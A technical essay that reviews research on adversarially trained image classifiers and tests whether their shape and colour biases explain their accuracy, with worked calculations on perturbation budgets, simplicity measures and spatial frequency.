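# Shape and Colour Biases in Adversarially Trained Image Classifiers, and How Much of Their Accuracy They Explain

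## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Adversarial training trains neural networks to withstand small changes to their input that an attacker has chosen to cause mistakes. It is a standard defence in image classification. Researchers often describe the resulting classifiers as biased towards simple cues, especially the shape and colour of objects, whereas ordinary classifiers depend more on texture. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) call this bias "a known fact" in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*. This description can suggest the stronger claim that the two biases account for most of what these classifiers get right. That claim needs separate evidence, and most published experiments do not measure how much of the classifiers' accuracy the biases explain.

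### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass the image through successive layers of small filters. Studies usually test them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The usual network is ResNet-50, a CNN with fifty layers and about 25 million adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ.

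Training sets those parameters. For an image x with correct label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) returns a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An optimiser works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Standard training therefore looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the data D:

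$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

This objective does not cover images that lie very close to x but never occur in the data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network can misclassify such images. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early CNN, classified correctly, and searched for hardly perceptible changes that would make it fail. In the examples they printed, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". They named such images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term the same way, as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change and is misclassified.

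The changes lower accuracy far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The standard example of an adversarial image, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change too small to see. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also explains why such a small change is enough. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can change every value in the direction that increases the sum, which then grows by ε × m × n.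 The effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes visibly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 input values.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, which is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. On handwritten digits this cut one network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses:

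$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here δ is a change to the image and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low on those worst cases. The label y stays fixed, which assumes that no change in S alters what the picture shows.

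Two choices define S: a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 3 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white, or to shift every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by about 0.008. Budgets in the two norms are not comparable. Papers often give ℓ∞ budgets on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so "8" means 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

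Exact methods for the inner maximisation are practical only for networks far smaller than a ResNet-50. Mądry and colleagues approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x, or at x itself.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how much the loss would rise for a small change in each value.
3. Take a step of fixed size in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every value moves up or down by the same amount, according to the sign of its gradient. Under the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to the chosen length.
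4. If the result lies outside the budget, move it back to the nearest permitted point (the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then give the altered image, with its original label, to the ordinary training procedure.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) used an ℓ2 budget of 3, a step size of 0.5 and seven steps per image, following earlier studies.

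PGD may miss the worst permitted change. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points differed but had very similar losses, and the team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, so accuracy under a PGD attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted change.

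A network trained in this way is a *robust network*, and the same architecture trained on unaltered images is a *standard network*. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered images a network classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly after an attack alters them, and it can be interpreted only if the norm, the budget and the attack are stated. These two accuracies are the predictive power that the shape and colour biases would have to explain.

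Robust networks are usually less accurate on clean images. Chen and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and the robust version 57.90%. Under attack, the standard network's accuracy fell to 0.35% and the robust network's to 36.11%. Training with larger budgets lowers clean accuracy further. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) reports results for a smaller network on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. Its clean accuracy was 83.32% after standard training, 79.11% with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 and 66.41% with a budget of 8.

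Clean accuracy can differ even between networks with the same architecture, norm and budget. The robust ResNet-50 that Carletti and colleagues examined, also with an ℓ2 budget of 3, has a clean accuracy of 62.83%, about five points higher than that of Chen and colleagues' network. Any estimate of the fraction of a network's accuracy that a cue supports must therefore use that network's own clean accuracy.

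### Shape, texture and colour

A *cue* is a kind of information in an image that can indicate its class. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, use "cue" for properties of the object and "feature" for what a network has learned. The distinction is useful because a network can have a feature that responds to a cue but make little use of it when classifying images.

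Geirhos and colleagues define *shape* as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. These include more than the silhouette, which is the outer boundary. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides shape into global geometry, such as the silhouette, and local geometry, meaning distinctive parts that do not repeat across the object. For example, an iPod and a comic book share a rectangular outline, so their shapes differ only in local geometry.

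*Texture* is a region whose statistics are the same throughout. Kim and colleagues define it more practically as a pattern, such as honeycomb, that stays recognisable in patches of various sizes cut from the image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines *colour* as chromatic information regardless of its position in the image.

These definitions overlap in some cases. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a single bottle has a shape, while many bottles side by side form a texture. Similarly, each spot on a leopard is a small closed contour, but the coat is a repeating pattern. Colour and shape can also overlap. A red fruit among green leaves of equal brightness has an outline only because the colours differ, so converting the photograph to grey removes the outline along with the colour.

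In practice, each experiment defines a cue by what its image manipulation removes or keeps. Zhang and Zhu say that shape and texture cannot be perfectly separated, and Burgert and colleagues concede that their own manipulations weaken a cue without eliminating it. Two manipulations that both count as "removing shape" can support very different conclusions about how much a network needs it. Burgert and colleagues removed shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces. With a 3 by 3 grid, which breaks up the overall outline, a standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts, it kept 28%.

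### How the claim arose

Geirhos and colleagues made *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. Standard CNNs mostly classified these images by texture, while human observers classified them by shape. Zhang and Zhu reported in 2019 that adversarial training produces networks that favour shape. Chen and colleagues extended the finding to the full ImageNet in 2020. Their adversarially trained networks chose the shape class in roughly two thirds of decisions on cue-conflict images, compared with a quarter for standard networks. The paper also reported that the hidden units of adversarially trained networks respond to simpler patterns.

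Researchers studied colour after shape and texture. Carletti and colleagues observed in 2022 that earlier work had concentrated on shape versus texture. They tested robust networks on images reduced to a single average colour and on images with coloured frames.

Two recent papers dispute parts of this history. Burgert and colleagues argue that standard CNNs depend mainly on local shape, so they never had the texture bias, in the form described, that adversarial training is supposed to remove. Kim and colleagues built a new set of test images and found that adversarial training had no significant effect on the preference for shape in those images, although it has a large effect in the older cue-conflict images.

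### Four measures

The word "bias" in these papers covers several quantities, and they can point in different directions for the same network.

*Preference* is which cue wins when two cues disagree. The standard measure is *shape bias*, computed on cue-conflict images. If a network gives the class of the shape on N_s images and the class of the texture on N_t images, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_t}$$

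The formula leaves out images that the network assigns to neither the shape's class nor the texture's. Kim and colleagues note that a network that correctly identifies shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time therefore gets the same score as one that does so 80% and 20% of the time. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at identifying texture, even if it has become no better at identifying shape.

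*Reliance* is how much accuracy falls when one removes a cue and keeps the others. Burgert and colleagues prefer this measure because, they argue, when cues conflict in a composite image, one can determine the network's prediction merely by being more conspicuous, and the network may depend heavily on a cue that seldom does so. Reliance can understate a network's use of two cues that carry the same information, because removing either one lowers accuracy only slightly.

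*Sufficiency* is how much accuracy remains when every cue but one is removed, for instance by showing only silhouettes. Low accuracy may mean that the network gets little from the cue, or that it fails because a black silhouette looks unlike anything in its training data. Geirhos and colleagues had this problem with silhouettes and line drawings, and used cue-conflict images partly to avoid it.

*Above-chance share* puts sufficiency on a common scale. Ten classes give a guesser 10% and a thousand classes give 0.1%, so raw accuracies from different tests do not compare. The measure takes the accuracy that exceeds guessing on the cue alone and divides it by the accuracy that exceeds guessing on ordinary images:

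$$\text{above-chance share} = \frac{\text{accuracy on the cue alone} - \text{chance}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

Burgert and colleagues rescale their results the same way, with chance at 0 and accuracy on the original images at 1, but they apply the scale to images with a cue removed. The shares for different cues can add up to more than 100% when cues duplicate one another, and to well below 100% when the network needs cues in combination.

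A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A network with 65% clean accuracy sorts images into 20 equally common classes, so chance accuracy is 5%.

| Measure | Test | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for shape | 1,000 cue-conflict images | 140 shape answers, 60 texture answers, 800 others | Shape bias of 70% |
| Reliance on shape | Images with shape removed | Accuracy falls from 65% to 25% | Loss of 40 points |
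| Sufficiency of shape | Silhouettes only | 17% correct | Accuracy of 17% |
| Above-chance share of shape | Silhouettes only | (17 − 5) / (65 − 5) | 20% |

This network's choices favour shape by more than two to one, and it loses most of its accuracy when shape is removed. Given shape alone, it misclassifies five images in six and keeps a fifth of its above-chance accuracy. These figures are consistent because the network may need the outline to use other information, such as the markings inside it.

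### The claim as an argument

In its strong form the claim runs:

1. Robust networks prefer shape to texture.
2. Robust networks depend more on colour than standard networks do.
3. The internal features of robust networks are simpler.
4. Shape and colour alone support most of the accuracy of robust networks.

Therefore the shape and colour biases explain the predictive power of robust networks.

Premise 1 is about preference, premise 2 is about reliance, and premise 4 is about how much of the above-chance accuracy the two cues together explain. One could test premise 4 with silhouettes filled with the object's average colour. Premise 3 is about the network's internal parts and doesn't determine what the network can do with any given cue, since simple parts can combine into a complicated whole.

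Premises 1 to 3 can all be true while premise 4 is false. Suppose the invented network scores 8% on images that show only an average colour, and its standard counterpart scores 6%. Suppose it also loses more accuracy than the counterpart when images turn grey, and has smoother filters. The first three premises then hold, but colour alone supports only 5% of the network's above-chance accuracy, against 20% for shape. Unless the two cues support far more accuracy together than they do separately, most of the accuracy comes from something else. This is possible because the first three premises are comparisons between two cues or two networks, and a cue can come out ahead in every comparison while contributing little in absolute terms.

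The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which is not enough on its own to establish the conclusion. If texture alone also supported most of a robust network's accuracy, success on shape and colour would not show which cues the network uses on ordinary photographs. If a standard network drew an equal share of its accuracy from shape and colour, that share would reflect how informative those cues are in the images rather than a bias specific to adversarial training.

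## Three meanings of simplicity

Researchers who link the shape and colour biases to simplicity apply "simple" to at least three things. Some apply it to the boundary that separates the classes, some to the patterns that hidden units respond to, and some to the cues themselves, counting shape and colour as simple but not texture. These meanings conflict, so a network that switches from texture to shape becomes more biased towards simplicity under one meaning and less under another.

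### Simple decision boundaries

A common explanation of why neural networks do well on new data is that ordinary gradient training picks simple solutions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) objected that this explanation lacked an exact definition of "simple". They built datasets in which several features each predict the label. They defined a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone.

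The basic features are single numbers. In a linear feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a k-slab feature, the two classes alternate across k separate regions of the line, so a 5-slab feature needs four thresholds and a 7-slab feature needs six. The main dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and a random rotation mixes all 50 together.

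Shah and colleagues measured how much the networks relied on a feature by randomising its value in each example, which removes its relation to the label. They scored the networks by AUC, which is 1 when a network ranks the two classes perfectly and 0.5 at chance. The networks still scored 1.00 with all 49 slabs randomised, but only 0.50 with just the linear feature randomised. The result was the same with 249 slabs. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was missing from the training data.

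The networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less informative. In another dataset, the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab feature could give 100%. The trained networks scored 94% to 95%, and randomising all the slab features hardly changed their accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The label y is +1 or −1. The linear feature equals y. The slab feature is 0 for the negative class, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for the positive class. The other d − 2 inputs are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights into each of the k hidden units satisfy

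$$|w_{\text{linear}}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{\text{slab}}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk\log d}}\right)$$

so the linear weight is larger by a factor of roughly √d. The reason lies in the gradient. Every example that activates a unit pushes its linear weight in the same direction. Positive examples at +1 and −1 push the slab weight in opposite directions and nearly cancel, and negative examples, at 0, do not push it at all.

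The version with real images stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Images in one class show a 0 above a car, and images in the other show a 1 above a truck. A linear classifier gets 99.9% accuracy from the digits and 68.9% from the photographs, while GoogLeNet, a CNN, gets 95.4% from the photographs alone. All four CNNs that Shah and colleagues trained on the stacked images, including a ResNet-50, used only the digit.

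Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy on the stacked images from 0.1% to 98.2%, but the network reportedly still ignored the photographs. The supporting table lists accuracies near 50% with the photographs randomised, which would mean that the network relied on them. The column heading should probably say that the digits were randomised, since elsewhere in the paper the standard networks from that column keep a perfect AUC without the photographs. The test is also weak because ignoring the photograph may be the best defence, however simple or complex the photograph is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of this size can turn any value between 0.2 and 0.8 into mid-grey, which erases much of a photograph but leaves a black-and-white digit legible.

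A second experiment avoids this problem. It uses ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, and the 7-slabs have three times the margin, so an attacker needs a larger change to push an example across a threshold. At ℓ2 budgets up to 0.25, adversarially trained networks with 1,000 units per layer reached 100% clean and robust accuracy using the 5-slabs alone. Adversarial training had made the networks use more of the simple features, but not the complex ones. From a budget of 0.3, where the 5-slabs no longer suffice, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%, although a classifier that used all twenty features could resist changes of up to about 0.62. Shah and colleagues attribute this failure to optimisation difficulties, so it is not clear evidence of a preference for simple features.

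It is unclear how far these results extend to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use semi-synthetic data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature". They treat the bias formally for networks with one hidden layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) show in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that features in two-layer networks with small initial weights cluster around a few directions early in training, however wide the hidden layer is. They also find that the bias grows stronger later in training when no single line separates the classes.

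The amount of data may also matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimises the combined length of a description of the model and a description of the labels given the model. A complex feature is worth using only when there are enough examples for it to shorten the label description by more than it lengthens the model description. In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, the linear feature carries no information about the label in a tenth of cases. A slab would save one bit in each of those cases, or about 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. The networks still used only the linear feature, so if this theory applies there, a network that uses a slab would have to take more than 4,000 extra bits to describe.

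### Simple units and simple cues

Chen and colleagues use "simplicity biases" for three changes that adversarial training makes to hidden units. The units respond to smoother patterns, to lower-level features such as colours and textures instead of objects, and to fewer kinds of input. Chen and colleagues infer from this that robust networks represent "even simpler functions" than standard ones. Carletti and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at the ReLU, a step that sets negative values to zero and gives CNNs much of their flexibility. In robust networks, more channels stay positive for every image, so the ReLU has no effect on them.

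A network made of simple units may not be simple overall. Chen and colleagues point out that a network of more restricted units needs more of them to match a complex one, so total complexity need not fall. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text, one of them adversarially. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the adversarially trained (robust) copy had 26% fewer active features, counted with a tool that splits a network's activity into separate patterns. Elimadi also counted the internal connections needed to reproduce the behaviour. To recover 70% of it, the robust copy needed more connections than the standard one (1,000 against 512). At 85% the two were equal, and at 95% the robust copy needed far fewer (2,000 against 16,000). This is one task in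 one small language model, but it shows that simpler representations do not guarantee a simpler computation by every measure.

In a third use of "simple", Carletti and colleagues call shape and colour "simple features", in contrast to texture, and say that biases towards them help robustness. They give no measure of simplicity in this sense. Shah and colleagues classify the same cues differently. In their example of telling white swans from bears, colour gives a simple, nearly linear rule that fails only on polar bears, while shape gives a complex rule that is almost always right. Elsewhere they list colour and texture as simple and shape as complex.

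### Why simplicity is both blamed for fragility and credited with robustness

Shah and colleagues argue that simplicity makes networks fragile, while Chen and colleagues argue that it makes them robust through a different mechanism.

The argument for fragility is that a network is easier to attack when its decision uses fewer features. Suppose pushing any one feature across its threshold takes a change of size m. That is enough to fool a network that uses only one feature. If the network averages d such features, the attacker has to shift many of them at once, which takes a total ℓ2 change of order m√d, or about 7m for 50 features. Shah and colleagues supported this by computing single perturbations that each fool a network on most inputs. On the stacked images, 99.3% of such a perturbation fell on the digit.

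Smooth filters should improve robustness because they give neighbouring pixels similar weights, so changes that alternate from pixel to pixel largely cancel in the sum. A network with smooth filters may use many features or only one in its final decision. If it uses only one, its robustness depends on how large a change that feature can withstand.

The stacked images show that dependence on the simplest feature cannot be the only cause of fragility. If the networks used only the digit under both kinds of training, the rise in robust accuracy from 0.1% to 98.2% must come from a change in how they processed the digit. Shah and colleagues call simplicity bias a contributing factor, and their data do not support a stronger claim.

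Sensitivity to coarse patterns does not guarantee robustness either. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They measured simplicity bias as sensitivity to coarse image content divided by sensitivity to fine content. Smoothing the activation function of a CLIP ResNet-50 raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a stronger bias did better on data unlike their training set, but models with a weaker bias tended to resist direct attacks such as PGD better. This counts against a general rule that simpler models are more robust, but it does not contradict what Chen and colleagues observed, because Chang and colleagues altered the bias directly rather than through adversarial training.

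### Mean colour, silhouettes and fine textures

Three cues show how far the meanings agree. The first, mean colour, is simple in all three senses. It consists of three averages, one for each colour channel. Each average weights every pixel equally, which makes it the smoothest filter possible. If one class is mostly yellow and the other mostly purple, a single linear piece separates them.

A silhouette has little spatial detail, since it consists of two uniform areas, and blurring leaves it recognisable. Even so, no linear classifier can sort silhouettes by class if they may be either black on white or white on black. Let x be a silhouette with pixel values of 0 and 1, so that 1 − x is the same shape with the tones reversed. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and chooses "cat" if it is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The scores of the two versions add up to

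$$(w\cdot x + b) + \big(w\cdot(1-x) + b\big) = \sum_i w_i + 2b$$

which does not depend on the shape. Correct answers on both versions of a cat would make this sum positive, and correct answers on both versions of a dog would make it negative, so the classifier must get at least one of the four wrong. A silhouette also separates two of the properties that Chen and colleagues group together. It is a smooth pattern, but a unit that recognises a cat's outline detects an object and not a low-level feature.

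A fine regular texture, such as stripes one pixel wide, is the opposite case. Shifting the stripes by one pixel reverses their tones, so by the same calculation, no linear classifier can tell both versions from plain grey. A CNN can do it with just one filter of alternating positive and negative weights, followed by a ReLU and an average over the image. The texture is low-level but not smooth, and an attacker can turn faint stripes grey by changing each pixel very slightly.

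| Cue | Does one linear piece suffice? | Smooth pattern? | Low-level feature? | Do authors call it simple? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | Yes, if each class has a typical colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silhouette | No | Mostly | No | Carletti and colleagues yes, Shah and colleagues no |
| Fine regular texture | No, but one filter detects it | No | Yes | Carletti and colleagues no, Shah and colleagues yes |

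A preference for shape over texture is thus a shift towards simple cues as Carletti and colleagues define simplicity, but towards complex cues as Shah and colleagues define it. Mean colour and silhouettes are both coarse cues, and only their coarseness clearly separates them from fine texture.

### What theory proves about adversarially trained solutions

Recent theorems do not settle whether adversarial training favours simple solutions, because they cover very restricted models or concern a different property. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies logistic regression, a linear classifier, under ℓ∞ attacks. Here the weighted-sum attack that Goodfellow and colleagues described solves the inner maximisation exactly. With ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights, the loss on an example is

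$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x + \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}\big)$$

The paper splits the weights after t training steps into a part along the robust max-margin direction, which leaves the largest margin after the attack, and a remainder. It proves that the remainder becomes negligible relative to the first part. An earlier proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs. The result identifies the solution precisely, but it cannot show that adversarial training reduces the number of linear pieces in the boundary, because a linear classifier's boundary always has exactly one. At most, the term ε‖w‖₁ discourages spreading small weights over many pixels.

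*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial data. The data contain robust features, which are sparse and withstand perturbation, and non-robust features, which are dense and easily perturbed. The paper proves that standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. The assumptions specify how robust each kind of feature is but not how simple it is, so applying the theorem to shape and texture requires separate evidence that they match these two kinds of feature.

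An older result points in the opposite direction. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks on which every classifier from a "simple" set fails under small ℓ∞ attacks. Robust classifiers exist for these tasks, but they are more complex, in some cases exponentially so. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) reports that robustness falls as the task becomes more complex. The two results are compatible because the 2020 paper compares different tasks, while Nakkiran compares classifiers on the same task. Merging cats and dogs into one class, for example, simplifies the task by removing the boundary between them, so an attacker has fewer boundaries to push an image across. Nakkiran's constructions prove that robustness can require a much more complex classifier, though not that it does for photographs, so the robust solution to a task is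 not always the simpler one.

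## Why adversarial training should favour coarse cues

During adversarial training, a cue helps a network only if the attacker cannot erase or imitate it within the perturbation budget. Faint, fine patterns take the smallest changes to erase, so training should favour coarser cues. It should favour shape and colour over texture only where shape and colour have more contrast or cover more of the image.

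### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, stated the condition exactly for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

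$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Standard training uses any feature that helps predict the label, but adversarial training discourages features whose correlation with the label an attacker can reverse.

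Ilyas and colleagues also showed that photographs contain such features. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen new class. They then relabelled it with that class, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when every image of a given class received the same new label. The lower figure is stronger evidence, because a network that relied on the visible objects in that second set would misclassify ordinary test images.

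Later papers dispute how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether noise-like patterns are useful in the way natural features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use features of the data from attacks that only exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues allow for the second kind. If adversarial training removes such blind spots, it can make a network more robust without changing the cues the network uses.

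### The cost of erasing a cue

These definitions do not mention shape, texture or colour. A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows which cues can meet the second definition.

Suppose the images of one class contain a pattern that the images of the other class lack. The pattern raises or lowers each of m pixel values by an amount a, its amplitude, so its ℓ2 norm is a√m. A linear detector multiplies the image by the pattern, value by value, adds up the products and divides by this norm. The pattern then raises the detector's score by a√m, and the best threshold lies halfway. A change to the image shifts the score by at most the change's own ℓ2 norm, and it shifts it by that much when it has the same form as the pattern. To cross the threshold, the attacker therefore needs a change of size

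$$\frac{a\sqrt{m}}{2}$$

An attacker can hide a cue by fading its pattern to half strength, or by adding a half-strength copy to an image without it. The cue remains usable if the change required is larger than the attack budget ε.

One colour channel of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 values, and the square root of that is 224. If two classes differ by 0.1 in the mean of this channel, the attacker needs 0.1 × 224 / 2 = 11.2, far more than the common budget of 3. The same calculation for other cues gives:

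| Cue | Amplitude | Pixel values | ℓ2 change needed | Survives a budget of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean colour | 0.1 | 50,176 | 11.2 | Yes |
| Faint texture on a 50 by 50 patch | 0.02 | 2,500 | 0.5 | No |
| Strong texture on a 100 by 100 patch | 0.2 | 10,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Filled square, 100 by 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 5 | Yes |
| One-pixel outline of the same square | 0.1 | 396 | 1.0 | No |

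Under an ℓ2 budget, adversarial training thus favours high-contrast cues that cover a large area, whether or not they are shape cues. The trained classifier should still use large, high-contrast textures but not faint outlines.

The calculation also shows whether the detector is robustly useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. If the two classes are equally common and σ is the standard deviation of the score over all images, then

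$$\rho = \frac{a\sqrt{m}/2}{\sigma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{a\sqrt{m}/2 - \epsilon}{\sigma}$$

A cue can have a positive γ and still carry little information. Suppose the channel's mean is normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean-colour detector is then right on 60% of images, and on 57% under attack. Suppose also that the faint texture is so regular that its score varies by only 0.1 within each class. Its detector is almost always right on clean images and almost always wrong under attack. Adversarial training would make a network give up the texture, despite its near-perfect accuracy on clean images, and keep the much less informative mean colour.

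An attacker may also turn one shape into another, which can take a smaller change than erasing it. A square 100 pixels wide and a disc of the same width differ in only about 2,150 pixels. At an amplitude of 0.1, moving the square halfway to a blank background takes a change of 5, while moving it halfway to the disc takes 2.3. If the attacker's budget is 3, a robust network could detect that an object is present but not which of the two shapes it is. At an amplitude of 0.2, it could detect the object and identify its shape.

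This calculation assumes a linear detector and a pattern whose exact position is known. Real networks recognise textures and objects in many positions, which takes more than a linear detector, so the table is only a rough guide to what they can use.

### What changes under an ℓ∞ budget

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the area of a cue no longer matters. An attack has to change each value by a/2 to halve a cue of amplitude a, however many values the cue covers, so the cue keeps more than half its strength if a exceeds 2ε.

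With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, a cue survives only if its amplitude is above roughly 0.031. The mean-colour difference, the strong texture and the filled square still survive, and the faint texture still fails. The thin outline now survives because its amplitude is 0.1. A tint of 0.03 over the whole channel fails, although it would just survive an ℓ2 budget of 3. ℓ∞ training should therefore preserve more small, sharp detail and fewer broad, faint differences than ℓ2 training.

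*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) reports results that agree with this prediction. It compares ResNet-50s trained with these two budgets, whose clean accuracies are close (62.83% for ℓ2 and 63.86% for ℓ∞). On images that keep only fine detail, the ℓ∞ network scored 30.70% and the ℓ2 network 26.17%. On blurred images, the ℓ2 network scored higher, at 40.31% against 38.52%. A wider ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. In the smaller ResNet-18, the ℓ∞ network was also better on fine detail, but the two were almost equal on blurred images. The differences are small, and each comes from a single pair of networks.

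### Spatial frequency

Most studies of coarse and fine cues describe them by *spatial frequency*. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a frequency measured in cycles per image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A low-pass filter blurs the image by removing the high frequencies, while a high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail.

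Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies. A wave that spans the whole image covers the same area whatever its frequency, so the size of the perturbation needed to erase it depends on its amplitude. High-frequency waves in photographs are usually faint, so a small perturbation can erase them. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) reason similarly in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that class boundaries lie farthest away along low-frequency directions, where photographs vary most. On this view, a preference for low frequencies follows from the statistics of photographs, and a strong high-frequency texture could still survive.

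Ilyas and colleagues proved a gradual version of this selection for two classes with normal distributions that have opposite means and the same covariance. The standard classifier divides the mean difference along each direction by the variance s in that direction, so it gives great weight to directions in which images vary little. For small enough budgets, robust training replaces s with

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

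where 1/λ grows with the budget. Take two directions with equal mean differences and variances of 1 and 0.01. The standard classifier weights the second direction 100 times as heavily as the first. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the ratio of the weights falls to about 9. The robust classifier still uses the low-variance direction, but much less.

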